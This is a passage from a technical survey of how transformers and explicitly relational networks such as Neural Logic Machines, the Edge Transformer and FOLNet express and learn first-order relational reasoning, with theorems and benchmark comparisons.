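| Neural Logic Machine, breadth 3 | Up to triples | 3 | About 125,000 |
| Edge Transformer | Pairs | 3 | 125,000 |
| Transformer with a token per triple | Triples | 3 | About 15.6 billion |

The third variable also saves depth. Suppose a network has to decide whether a path of at most k edges connects two marked nodes. With breadth 2, the marks spread one edge per layer, and Luo and colleagues proved that the depth must grow in proportion to k. Their example has two separate chains with one marked node at the end of each chain or both on the same chain. The machine can't tell these cases apart until the two marks could have met in the middle. With breadth 3, the machine can join paths to paths:

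Above(x, y) ← Above(x, z) and Above(z, y)

If Above starts equal to On, each round doubles the distance it covers. Six rounds, or about twelve layers, are enough for 64 steps, whereas breadth 2 needs at least about 32 layers. The number of layers still has to grow with the height of the tower, but much more slowly. Luo and colleagues conjecture that at fixed precision, greater depth keeps adding expressive power at every breadth, but they have not proved it. At unlimited precision the conjecture is false, because for n objects and breadth B, depth beyond roughly n to the power B − 1 adds nothing.

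### What a transformer can do in one pass

These theorems about graphs don't apply to a language model that reads the same facts as text, because its tokens have names and positions that distinguish Cara from Finn. A transformer's limits come from its number of layers and how much information attention can move in each one.

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) introduces a form of attention that scores three tokens at a time. One such layer of constant size can compose two binary relations, as the grandparent rule does, while a single layer of standard attention must grow with the input to do so. *Poly-attention* (2026) shows that a single layer of the three-token kind needs almost as many attention heads as there are tokens to look up f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), which takes three steps in a row. A head is one of several attention computations that run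 side by side in a layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that even to find a node's only child in a graph with M edges, one standard layer needs a size that grows at least in proportion to M, where size is the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits per number.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends such limits to deeper models. For every L, there is a task of composing functions in L steps that a model with L − 1 layers of full attention cannot solve, even if it has exponentially many layers of linear attention, which needs less compute, in between. The proof relies on no unproved assumption, but the result has little bearing on real models because, even for L = 2, the paper's bound on the length of the hard prompts is the product of heads, width and precision, all raised to the power 1,024.

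Another line of work starts from the transformer and looks for a logic large enough to describe it. In this logic, the objects are positions in a text, and the basic atoms are statements such as "token i is the letter a". Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, add a *majority quantifier*, which is true when a statement holds for at least half the positions. Their example describes texts made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

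- for a majority of positions i, token i is a;
- for a majority of positions j, token j is b;
- there are no positions k and l such that token k is a, token l is b, and l comes before k.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every transformer that classifies texts, some sentence in this logic gives the same answer on every text of every length. The theorem assumes that the weights are fixed and that the number of bits used for each number in the computation grows with the logarithm of the text's length. With a fixed number of bits, a head can't spread its attention evenly over a long enough text, because the weight on each of the n tokens, 1/n, rounds to zero. They calculate that this happens beyond about 100 million tokens for standard 16-bit numbers and beyond about 2,000 for one 8-bit format.

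The theorem goes in one direction only, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that transformers can't compute many of the sentences in the logic. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) studies transformers with a simplified form of attention and blank tokens added to the input. It shows that they can compute everything the majority logic can express if the number of blank tokens can grow as any fixed power of the text's length. The blank tokens provide working space. For a text of n tokens, n² blank tokens would be enough to give every pair its own vector.

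In *hard attention*, each position attends to exactly one other. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proved that hard-attention transformers without padding are exactly equivalent to linear temporal logic if each position attends only to positions on one side of it and the model has no other information about position. This logic describes a text with terms such as "at some earlier position" and "ever since". It can express that a's and b's alternate, but not that a string of a's has even length. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) showed that transformers with ordinary soft attention over earlier tokens and a fixed number of bits are equivalent to the part of this logic that needs only "at some earlier position".

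### Writing down intermediate steps

All these limits apply to a single pass through the network. Language models usually generate text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proof does not work in that case.

How much the extra text helps depends on its length. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) summarizes earlier results. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer can solve only problems that a computer can solve with memory that also grows logarithmically. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can solve every problem in NC¹, a class that includes evaluating nested logical formulas. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) covers the case where the number of steps can be any polynomial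 in the input's length, such as its square or cube. Transformers can then solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The newest work, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), classifies problems by the number of steps they need and lets the transformer's numerical precision grow with the combined length of input and steps.

Depth is a partial substitute. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) cites proofs that transformers gain expressive power when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, much as doubling the paths helps a Neural Logic Machine.

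Written steps also weaken the case for built-in binary atoms. A transformer that writes "Ann is above Bob" has stored a binary atom as text, outside its vectors. It can write as many as it has room for and look them up later. Truth tables let a network update all pairs at once, but they don't let it compute anything that a transformer with enough written steps couldn't.

### A formula that nobody could read

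If every transformer is equivalent to a formula, that formula might help people interpret the model, as Merrill and Sabharwal hope. Each part of a logical sentence states a condition on the text, while the modules inside a transformer pass along vectors with no fixed meaning.

However, a formula equivalent to a transformer need not explain how it reasons. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof first turns the transformer into a circuit of gates that count their inputs, then relies on a known equivalence between such circuits and the majority logic. The resulting sentence describes the circuit's wiring. It need not contain a part that means Parent(x, y), even if the transformer answers every question about families correctly. The theorem also implies that, for any transformer and any text, one can define two whole numbers such that the transformer's answer is a particular binary digit of their quotient.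 Computing that digit would give the answer without explaining how the model reasons.

The formula can also be far too long to read. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) showed how to translate any hard-attention transformer into a temporal logic formula whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size. An earlier method could produce doubly exponential formulas. But for some transformers, every equivalent formula is exponentially long. The example transformers use attention to count up to 2^(2^N), while their size grows only polynomially in N. For N = 10, 2^(2^N) has 309 digits. The same compactness makes it intractable in the worst case even to check whether a transformer accepts any text at all.

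One method always finds a formula for a transformer with hard attention, but the formula may be too long to write down or read. Bergsträßer and colleagues deliberately constructed the worst cases, and a trained model might have a much shorter formula. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that their logic never needs quantifiers nested more than two deep, but a formula with little nesting can still be enormous. They leave translating real transformers to future work.

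To show that a graph neural network can compute a formula, Barceló and colleagues give each part of the formula its own position in every node's vector. That position holds 1 if the part is true of the node and 0 if it is not. Anyone who knew the layout could read off the reasoning layer by layer. But this only proves that suitable weights exist, and training won't necessarily produce them.

### What training finds

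Most theoretical work on transformers is about what they can express rather than what they can learn, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes. Some of the papers that prove theorems about graph neural networks and Neural Logic Machines also include experiments.

Barceló and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a node x satisfies "x is red, and some node is blue". A single layer with a readout got every node right. Without readouts, even seven layers reached only 89% on chain-shaped graphs, as the theory predicts. The theory matched the training results less well for a formula with three nested quantifiers. Some network with readouts computes this formula exactly, but the trained network with three readout layers got 82% of nodes right on its training graphs and 75% on larger ones, and adding more layers brought no significant improvement.

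Luo and colleagues tested the grandparent rule itself, training on families of 20 people and testing on families of 80:

| Neural Logic Machine | Accuracy, 20 people | Accuracy, 80 people |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth 2, maximum | 82.3% | 65.6% |
| Breadth 2, sum | 82.9% | 64.6% |
| Breadth 3, maximum | 100% | 100% |
| Breadth 3, sum | 100% | 35.7% |

As the theorems imply, breadth 2 failed and breadth 3 could succeed. But summing, which makes a machine more expressive by letting it count, ruined performance on larger families. The last figure and the one for breadth 2 with sums add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that on large families one machine answered "no" for nearly every pair and the other answered "yes". A sum grows with the number of people, so the sums for large families were probably far outside the range of values in training.

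Enough breadth didn't guarantee success either. A machine of breadth 4 can express "four nodes are all connected to one another", but after training with the maximum it reached only 82% on graphs of the training size, and Luo and colleagues don't know why.

The paper also proves a theorem about generalization. If some machine with a fixed number of bits solves a problem, then there is a size N such that any machine of the same design that is right on every graph smaller than N is right on all graphs. This would justify trusting a trained machine on worlds of any size, but the machine would have to be checked on every possible graph smaller than N, not just a random sample, and the proof gives no usable value for N. The proof relies on the number of different machines to rule out being finite, but the paper's bound on the number of possible mappings is already about 10^616 when each internal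 representation has just 8 bits.

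## Head-to-head tests against transformers on relational reasoning

Dong and colleagues did not test transformers, but several groups have since trained transformers, or parts of them, and networks with explicit relations on the same problems. Their tests usually introduced new objects, longer chains of reasoning, or new combinations of familiar words.

Most of the networks in these studies have less built-in logic than a Neural Logic Machine. They compute a number or a vector for a pair of objects, but its meaning is learned during training, and few have an operation for "and" or "for all".

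### Comparing objects without passing on their features

*An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* (Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2020) introduced PrediNet, which turns a picture into statements about pairs of objects. An ordinary image network first turns each patch of the picture into a vector. Each of PrediNet's 32 heads then uses attention to select two objects, computes 16 numbers for each, and subtracts one object's numbers from the other's. If one of these numbers happened to measure brightness, a difference of zero would mean that the two objects are equally bright. The head passes on only the 16 differences and the positions of the two objects, so the rest of the network never receives either object's original numbers.

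The tests used coloured shapes on a 3 × 3 grid. Each training shape was made of five squares, and each test shape was made of six, in colours that never appeared in training. One of the models compared with PrediNet was a standard multi-head attention module, which replaced PrediNet between the same image and output networks. The table gives accuracy on the new shapes after 100,000 batches of training, averaged over ten runs. Guessing would score 50% on the first four tasks and 25% on the last.

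| Task | Plain two-layer network | Attention module | PrediNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two of the objects identical? | 96.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Do three objects in a line have identical ends? | 98.8% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| Does the top object reappear in the bottom row? | 94.8% | 88.4% | 98.5% |
| Does it reappear, with the other two bottom objects different? | 84.4% | 54.7% | 95.4% |
| Do two objects share a colour, a shape, both or neither? | 66.9% | 96.9% | 97.8% |

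PrediNet beat the attention baseline on all five tasks, but the plain two-layer network also beat it on four of them. The baseline was a single attention module, and its losses to such a simple network suggest that it is a poor stand-in for a full transformer.

A transfer experiment is more convincing. Shanahan and colleagues trained each network to recognize five patterns in columns of objects, such as "the first two match and the third differs". They then retrained only the output network on the same patterns in rows. PrediNet reached 85%, while every other network stayed at chance. But in another experiment, where the networks trained on row patterns and the final task was to match two rows, PrediNet beat only two of the four other networks.

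Each number PrediNet produces has the form of a logical statement, such as "objects 2 and 5 are 0.1 apart on scale 7". Shanahan and colleagues wrote out 64 such statements from a small PrediNet as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, and ran queries on it. But they had no intuitive idea of what the scales, which serve as the predicates, measured. Some heads also picked out halves or corners of shapes as objects.

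### Attention that copies labels instead of contents

The Abstractor, introduced in *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention* (Altabaa, Webb and colleagues, 2023), keeps more of the transformer and changes one thing about attention. It computes the usual scores, but instead of an object's features it copies a "symbol", a vector that identifies the object without describing it. In the simplest version, each position in the list has its own symbol. If object 2 has a high score with object 5, object 2's new vector will contain a lot of symbol 5 and none of object 5's features.

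One test compared the Abstractor with a transformer on sorting. Each network had to learn to sort lists of ten objects, drawn from a set of 48 random objects with a hidden order, from between 100 and 3,000 sorted examples. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than the transformer, although it was smaller (386,954 parameters against 469,898). A control model with the same design as the Abstractor, but with standard attention for reading the objects, also needed many more examples. So the advantage came from leaving out the objects' features, not from extra layers or parameters.

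Altabaa and colleagues then tested whether learning one order would help with another. They first trained both networks on a version of the task with part of the order shuffled. This greatly sped up the Abstractor's learning of the original order but did not help the transformer.

Sorting depends only on how the objects compare, so it suits the Abstractor well, but in most real problems the objects' own features matter too. Altabaa and colleagues therefore gave the network both an Abstractor and a standard encoder for a set of mathematics problems, such as solving equations and expanding polynomials. They compared it with two transformers, one of which they widened until it had about as many parameters. The network with an Abstractor did better than both on all five kinds of problem, even with two million training examples for each kind. The score was the share of characters the network predicted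 correctly when given all the earlier characters of the correct answer, which is easier than getting whole answers right.

Training normally determines what the scores in an Abstractor head mean, but in one experiment Altabaa and colleagues chose the meanings themselves. They used the card game SET, in which players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of colour, number, pattern and shape. The researchers trained one head to recognize "same colour", another "same number", and so on, then initialized a network with these heads and trained it to recognize valid triples. It learned from almost as few examples as a network given the correct answers to all 12 comparisons (four for each of the three pairs of cards). This is a simple way to get named atoms, though the later training could change what the heads measured.

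### The case for ordinary transformers

If explicit relations only save data, a transformer with enough data should match a network that has them. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) proved in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that this happens for a large family of tasks. Each task consists of a fixed set of templates with blanks, and each template has its own label. In the simplest task, the network labels two identical symbols +1 and two different symbols −1. It trains on examples such as AA, BB and AB, and is tested on symbols it has never seen, such as CC and CD.

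They showed that a classical fully connected network will fail on new symbols however many examples it gets. A wide enough transformer will succeed, and its error is at most

C × √(log(1/δ) / n) + C × √(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity of the data, ρ, is 1 divided by the chance that the most common symbol fills a blank in a given example. If no symbol appears in more than one example in 50, ρ is at least 50. Halving this bound requires four times as many examples and four times the diversity, so a million examples with the same ten symbols would not be enough.

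The theorem covers a one-layer transformer whose width tends to infinity and whose weights stay random except in the final step. Real language models are very different, but the reason for the result should carry over to them. Attention compares the vectors at every pair of positions, so it has access to a table with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol. This table, which is identical for AA and CC, is the truth table of a binary predicate, Same(i, j), and the transformer's architecture already includes the comparisons needed to compute it.

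Based on this, Boix-Adserà and colleagues added one trainable number to each attention head, which controls how much the table for Same contributes to the attention scores. On several template tasks, this cut the data needed by about a factor of ten. PrediNet's tasks are also mostly about sameness, so the same change might give a transformer much of PrediNet's advantage without a new architecture.

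Transformers did worse when the answer had to be a new symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that as the vectors get longer, early training stops making progress on copying a symbol absent from the training data. A second trainable number per head fixes this by letting the head pass a symbol straight through. They also added both numbers to GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, which gave it 288 more. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 5.5% on a small set of Wikipedia articles and by 2.6% on a larger one.

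GPT-2 also learned a template task better if it had first been trained on ordinary text. After that training, some of its attention heads had a pattern of weights much like the one the extra number provides. Boix-Adserà and colleagues think this might explain the improvement. If so, a pretrained language model would need less help than experiments that start from random weights suggest.

However, a template has a fixed length. The theorem covers new symbols in familiar arrangements, but not problems that take more steps than those in training.

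### Longer chains of relatives

The Edge Transformer, which keeps a vector for every pair of objects, was designed for such problems. It updates the vector for (x, y) using what Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021) call triangular attention in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*. For each object z, the network transforms the vectors for (x, z) and (z, y) and multiplies them number by number. It then adds up the results for all z, using attention weights that also depend on both vectors. This is a soft version of the rule for grandparents, in which the multiplication acts somewhat like "and" and the weighted sum over z acts somewhat like "there is a z".

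Bergen and colleagues tested the Edge Transformer on CLUTRR, a benchmark of family relationships. A typical problem gives the facts that link two people through several relatives and asks how the two are related. Training problems had chains of up to three or four facts, and test problems had up to ten. The baselines were transformers that received the given relationships as labels on pairs of people and used wider vectors than the Edge Transformer (320 numbers instead of 200). The Edge Transformer beat them by large margins.

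They also tested one variant of triangular attention in which the vector for (z, y) only helped to set the attention weights, and another in which it contributed to the result but not to the weights.

| | Trained on up to 3 facts, tested on 6 | Trained on up to 3, tested on 10 | Trained on up to 4, tested on 6 | Trained on up to 4, tested on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer | 82.0% | 58.1% | 98.1% | 92.1% |
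| (z, y) affects only the weights | 54.4% | 30.7% | 92.6% | 75.2% |
| (z, y) affects only the result | 84.4% | 51.4% | 95.9% | 78.7% |

All three versions store a vector for every pair, so storage alone does not explain the success on long chains. The network also has to combine the two relationships properly.

The vectors are not logical atoms, however. Nobody knows which numbers in the vector for (Ann, Cara) represent "grandmother", if any do. Bergen and colleagues point out that their network contains no logical gates or rule templates and does not make its rules explicit. Because it combines every pair with every third object, it could handle only about a hundred objects on the hardware of the time.

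A later network, described in Khalid and Schockaert's *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024), did slightly better on the same benchmark with much less computation. It starts from one person, say Ann, and keeps a list of probabilities for everyone else, one for each basic relation that person could have to Ann. It learns a table that gives the result of following one basic relation by another. Suppose it gives Bob a probability of 0.9 of being Ann's child and 0.1 of being her nephew, and one of the given facts is that Cara is Bob's child. If the table is correct, the network will give Cara a probability of 0.9 of being Ann's grandchild and 0.1 of being her great-niece.

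When several paths connect two objects, the network combines their evidence by taking the minimum or product of each relation's probabilities across the paths, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, if one path leaves relations A and B equally likely and another leaves A and C equally likely, only A remains possible, whereas adding the probabilities would keep all three.

After training on CLUTRR chains of up to four facts, the product version got 98% right on chains of ten. The Edge Transformer got 92%, a standard graph network with attention got 68%, and the two best programs that learn explicit rules got 97% and 98%. The Edge Transformer was the only transformer in the main comparison, so this experiment mostly compares different kinds of explicit relations.

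When Khalid and Schockaert removed the restriction to probabilities and let the numbers take any value, average accuracy on CLUTRR fell from 99% to 36%. The order in which the network combines facts also mattered. Going from left to right along a chain such as "father, father, brother, daughter, brother, mother" produces a distant cousin partway through, a relation that might never have come up in training. Combining "daughter, brother, mother" first could avoid this. The network therefore works from both ends of the chain and combines the results. With only the forward direction, accuracy on chains of ten fell to 82%.

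They also built puzzles about regions in space. In these, a single path of facts often leaves several possibilities open ("a overlaps b or lies inside it"), and the answer can be found only by combining paths. Programs that learn rules for single paths can't do this. The version that takes minimums averaged 96% overall and 80% on the hardest puzzles, which had three paths of nine facts each. The Edge Transformer also did well but fell behind on the hardest puzzles.

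These probabilities are closer to atoms than the Edge Transformer's vectors are, because each one is the probability of a particular relation between two particular objects. But the basic relations are learned in training and have no names. I used "child" and "nephew" above only for illustration. In the network, a familiar relation such as "mother" is a mixture of basic ones.

### New combinations of words

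Language adds a difficulty because the relations are not part of the input, so a parser has to work out, for example, that one word is the subject of another. Bergen and colleagues trained parsers on about 100,000 questions and tested them on questions with familiar words in unfamiliar constructions. The table shows how often each network got the whole grammatical structure of a question right, for three ways of splitting the questions into training and test sets.

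| | Division 1 | Division 2 | Division 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 75.3% | 59.3% | 48.0% |
| Transformer with the same weights in every layer | 80.1% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| Older recurrent network | 96.6% | 71.4% | 56.8% |
| Edge Transformer | 97.4% | 89.5% | 89.1% |

The Edge Transformer's 30-point lead in the last column comes partly from using the same weights in every layer, not only from its explicit pairs. With separate weights for each layer and no other change to its settings, its score on the third division fell from 89.1% to 37.2%, below that of the standard transformer. Sharing weights is not enough by itself, as the second row shows. Letting (z, y) affect only the attention weights lowered the score much less, to 84.5%. On COGS, another test of new combinations, the same change had no clear effect (87.8% instead of 87.4%). The close match with the grandparent rule therefore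 mattered little for parsing, though it mattered a lot for family relationships.

The format of the answer may matter more. In both of these tests, the network had to label pairs of words, and the Edge Transformer has a vector for each pair. When the Edge Transformer had to translate questions into database queries, writing one symbol at a time, it averaged 24.7% on the three divisions, compared with 21.3% for a transformer with shared weights. On questions drawn from the same mix as the training questions, they scored 99.1% and 98.5%, respectively.

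### Where transformers win

A knowledge graph is a database of binary atoms such as BornIn(Curie, Warsaw). One can ask it questions in first-order logic, such as "which prizewinners were born in Warsaw and did not study there?" Researchers have built many specialized methods for answering these questions when some of the facts are missing. *Enhancing Transformers for Generalizable First-Order Logical Entailment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with transformers that store the facts in their weights. The transformers outperformed the specialized methods in tests that covered both unseen facts and unseen types of question.

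Zheng and colleagues also found that earlier work had paired transformers with unsuitable ways of encoding the position of each symbol, which suggests that some published baselines were weaker than they needed to be. Their own design, TEGA, still uses logic. It is a transformer modified to take account of the logical structure of the question, and they report that it generalized significantly better. The competing methods in this study were methods for answering database queries, so we cannot infer from its result how the Edge Transformer would have done.

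Khalid and Schockaert's results help explain why specialized designs can lose on knowledge graphs. They compared their model with NBFNet, a graph network with fewer logical restrictions. On CLUTRR chains of ten facts, their model scored 98% and NBFNet scored 53%. But NBFNet did better on six of eight standard benchmarks for filling in missing facts, where the test problems need no longer chains than the training problems. The restrictions that help a network follow long chains can hurt its performance when it only needs to learn statistical patterns.

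### Keeping track of what is still possible

In the most recent of these designs, the atoms do have names. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that solves puzzles by crossing out possibilities, much as a person solves a Sudoku. For a Sudoku grid, it keeps 729 numbers, one for each combination of 81 cells and 9 digits, to represent whether that digit is still possible in that cell. In logical terms, these numbers are the truth table of a binary predicate, Possible(cell, digit).

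A small transformer reads this table and gives a new confidence for each entry. The program around it then crosses out every digit with a confidence below about 0.1. If each cell has one digit left, the puzzle is solved. If not, the program picks an undecided cell at random, fills in the digit that the transformer rates highest, and continues. A separate output of the transformer estimates whether the puzzle has become impossible, and if so, the program restarts from the original puzzle. Only the table passes from one step to the next, so anyone can follow the solution by reading it.

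The network has 800,000 parameters and trained on 1,000 very hard puzzles. Averaged over three training runs, it solved 99.988% of 422,786 test puzzles, and 99.999% when it had more time to search. It gave only 4 wrong answers in about 1.27 million attempts, and in the other failures it gave no answer. Two earlier recurrent networks with 27 million and 5 million parameters solved 55.4% and 79.5%. (Large language models without special training solved between 44% and 68%.)

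The fairest comparison is with Sotaku, a recurrent transformer of the same size and nearly the same design, but without the crossing out. It solved 98.96%, so the two are close in accuracy. But Sotaku had trained on 2.7 million puzzles, and all its failures were wrong answers. The figure of 1,000 puzzles somewhat understates the newer network's training data, because Davis and colleagues also trained it on rotated, reflected and renumbered copies, and a single Sudoku has up to 2.9 million of those. Trained without the copies, the newer network solved 96.5% and got the other 3.5% wrong.

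The network is reliable even though it sometimes makes wrong deductions. In a version with half the training, 1.8% of the digits it crossed out were correct, including those it crossed out after a wrong guess. Yet that version gave no wrong answers in 30,720 attempts, because it usually detected the contradiction and started again. When Davis and colleagues removed the output that detects contradictions, it answered 300 of 409 puzzles wrongly. The network solved 99.8% of large mazes, but its failures were wrong answers, mostly paths slightly longer than the shortest one.

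These results depend on having one fixed set of rules. A simple adaptation of the network reached only about 36% on ARC-AGI, and searching did not help. Each task in that set of puzzles has its own rule that the solver must discover.

### More data and bigger baselines

Davis and colleagues also ran a control that most of these studies lack. They trained the same transformer on a variant of Sudoku made of hexagons, either to cross out possibilities or to predict the finished puzzle. They then tested the network trained to cross out possibilities both with its search and with a single pass.

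| | 1,000 training puzzles | 2,000 training puzzles | Trained on 6–8 hexagons, tested on 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing out, with search | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Crossing out, single pass | 95.5% | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| Direct prediction | 88.9% | 97.6% | 78.4% |

In a single pass, crossing out digits improved the score over direct prediction by almost seven percentage points with 1,000 puzzles, but made no difference with 2,000. On larger puzzles, the two methods scored the same in a single pass, and the whole gain of about 20 points came from the search. The search works because the numbers have fixed meanings, so an ordinary program can use them to cross out digits, make guesses and start again. After training only on puzzles with 4 to 6 hexagons, the network with search solved 77.2% of puzzles with 7 to 10 hexagons, but still gave wrong answers to 15.8%. Direct prediction solved 32.6%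 and crossing out in a single pass solved 54.0%, so the training method also helped here.

The most common advantage in these studies is learning from fewer examples. Larger baselines did not remove this advantage, but it shrank with more data. The transformer in the sorting experiment could do the task after 3,000 examples, and with enough training questions the Edge Transformer led by less than a point on familiar kinds of question. Higher final accuracy is therefore a weak argument for explicit relations when data is plentiful and the test problems resemble the training problems.

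Longer chains are a stronger argument because performance on them depends less on the amount of training data than on what it contains. The Edge Transformer scored 58% on chains of ten after training on 35,000 examples with up to three facts each, and 92% after training on only 15,000 examples with up to four. Nobody in these studies checked whether a standard transformer would catch up on CLUTRR if it were trained on even longer problems. The transformers tested there also had to answer in a single pass, without writing down intermediate relationships.

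## Pretraining on text with explicit one- and two-place atoms

Most of the networks in those comparisons trained on a single kind of problem. Language models first train on a large body of general text (pretraining), then briefly on a particular task (fine-tuning). In *Learning Language Representations with Logical Inductive Bias*, Chen (2023) took this approach with FOLNet (First-Order Logic Network), which keeps a set of numbers for every pair of tokens. FOLNet has the same inputs and outputs as BERT, a transformer from 2018, and the same main training exercise, filling in words hidden from a text. It can therefore replace BERT in any task, which makes the comparison unusually direct.

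### Tokens as objects, truth as log-odds

FOLNet's objects are the tokens of a text. Its unary atoms identify each token, so TokenID₅₀₀(x) means "x is number 500 in the vocabulary". Its binary atoms give distances, so RelDist₃(x, y) means "y is three tokens after x". Distances beyond 63 all count as 63. If the input has two texts, another unary atom gives each token's text, and pairs of tokens from different texts get a special distance.

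These atoms have exact meanings, but a lookup replaces them with learned numbers before the first layer. The base model uses 768 numbers for each token and 64 for each pair. Chen then treats each number as the log-odds of some atom, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the atom is true. A value of 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%, so changing the sign gives the log-odds of the atom's negation.

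An "and" of several atoms becomes a weighted sum of their log-odds, which Chen derives as an approximation. A weight of 1 includes an atom, −1 includes its negation and 0 leaves it out, and training can set the weight to any value in between. The approximation can be poor because a nearly certain atom can outweigh a false one. If one atom has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.1, the chance that both are true is at most 0.1, but adding their log-odds gives a probability of 0.92.

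The full derivation also covers the "if" in a Horn clause. When the body of a rule is false, the rule gives no information about its head, so Chen's formula leaves the head at 50%. The network's operators omit this step, on the grounds that one can read "if" as "if and only if".

### The seven operators

The most general rule for deriving pairs from pairs would need a weight for every combination of two pairs and two predicates, or about 1.1 trillion weights for a text of 128 tokens. Chen therefore allows only rules that sum over either tokens or predicates, not both at once. Each resulting operator multiplies a kernel K, which represents the rule, by a set of premises v. In the formulas below, a runs over tokens and w over predicates. The examples are Chen's, slightly reworded.

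| Operator | Type | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| bool | unary, unary → unary | u(x) = Σ_w K_w(x) · v_w(x) | x is edible if x is a mushroom and not toxic |
| join | binary, unary → unary | u(x) = Σ_a K(x, a) · v(a) | x is a US citizen if x was born in a, and a is in the US |
| cjoin | unary, binary → unary | u(x) = Σ_a K(a) · v(x, a) | as for join, with the two roles swapped |
| mu | binary, binary → unary | u(x) = Σ_a K(x, a) · v(x, a) | x has a job if x applied to a and got an offer from a |
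| assoc | unary, unary → binary | u(x, y) = Σ_w K_w(x) · v_w(y) | x and y are in the same state if one is San Francisco and the other Los Angeles |
| prod | unary, binary → binary | u(x, y) = Σ_w K_w(x) · v_w(x, y) | x graduated from y if x is a graduate and studied at y |
| trans | binary, binary → binary | u(x, y) = Σ_a K(x, a) · v(a, y) | x is a grandfather of y if x is the father of a, and a is a parent of y |

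The trans operator has the same form as the grandparent rule and works much like the triangular attention in the Edge Transformer. But the four operators that sum over tokens use a softmax, which makes the kernel's weights positive and rescales them to sum to 1. These operators therefore compute an average, whereas "there is an a" requires a maximum.

The difference appears when somebody has two children. Suppose Bob is Cara's parent, with log-odds of 4 (98%), and everybody else has log-odds of −4 (2%) for being her parent. If Bob is Ann's only child, trans can put nearly all of Ann's weight on Bob, and the atom "Ann is Cara's grandparent" gets a value close to 4. If Ann also has a daughter, Beth, each child gets half the weight. The value is then the average of 4 and −4, which is 0 (50%), even though Ann is still Cara's grandparent. A later layer can still learn that 0 means "yes" here,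 because a stranger would get −4, but the value is no longer the log-odds of the atom.

FOLNet also differs from the rule-learning systems in how it gets its rules. In ∂ILP, the weights on the rules are fixed once training ends, whereas FOLNet computes its kernels afresh for every text and every layer by applying a trained matrix to the current atoms. A trained FOLNet therefore contains no fixed list of Horn clauses that someone could print. Chen justifies this design by arguing that "A if B" is itself a statement that can be true or false, so the network may derive it like any other atom.

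### A transformer is the case with one branch

Two of these operators, assoc and join, make up the attention in an ordinary transformer. Assoc computes the score for a pair from the query of x and the key of y, and join uses the scores to average information from the other tokens. The bool operator corresponds to the feed-forward layer, and the three together make up the whole transformer.

FOLNet writes each of these scores into the numbers for its pair and passes them to the next layer, where trans, prod and mu can use them, whereas a transformer does not pass the scores on. Chen describes this as two branches, one for unary atoms and one for binary atoms, that feed each other at every layer; a transformer has only the unary branch.

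This view also explains the learned vector that many transformers add for the distance between two tokens when they compute attention. Chen shows that these additions are restricted versions of prod and mu, in which the pair's vector depends only on the distance. In FOLNet, that vector can depend on everything the network has computed about the two tokens so far.

### What the binary branch adds

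The main test was GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging grammar, recognizing paraphrases and deciding whether one text follows from another. Chen fine-tuned the network separately on each of eight GLUE tasks. The full base model, with 138 million parameters, averaged 87.7, compared with 83.1 for the published BERT, which has 110 million parameters.

The models in that comparison differ in several ways, so Chen also trained a BERT model on the same text and with the same settings as FOLNet, then added the parts of FOLNet one by one. Each score is the median of five runs.

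| Network | Parameters | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's own BERT | 110 million | 82.7 |
| FOLNet with join and assoc, 12 numbers per pair | 110 million | 84.0 |
| The same, with distances as binary atoms | 109 million | 84.7 |
| The same, with 64 numbers per pair | 110 million | 85.1 |
| Adding trans | 110 million | 86.2 |
| Adding prod | 117 million | 86.7 |
| Adding mu | 124 million | 87.3 |
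| Adding cjoin | 138 million | 87.7 |

The total gain is 5.0 points, 3.5 of them with the parameter count held at about 110 million. The last three operators add the other 1.5 points and 28 million parameters. Chen did not train a BERT with 138 million parameters, so it is unclear how much of the 1.5 points comes from the operators themselves. Size alone probably does not explain most of it, because the published large BERT, with 340 million parameters, averaged only 84.1.

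The table shows that FOLNet makes better use of its parameters than BERT does, but not that it makes better use of a given amount of computing time. Trans combines every pair of tokens with every third token, which adds computation but almost no parameters.

The gain from trans is concentrated in one task, RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another. Trans raised the RTE score from 74.7 to 80.9 but changed the scores for sentiment and grammar by only 0.1. This is roughly what one would hope for from an operator that chains relations. RTE also has just 2,500 training examples, the fewest of the eight tasks. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, trans added only 1 point. This fits the earlier experiments, where explicit relations helped most when data was scarce.

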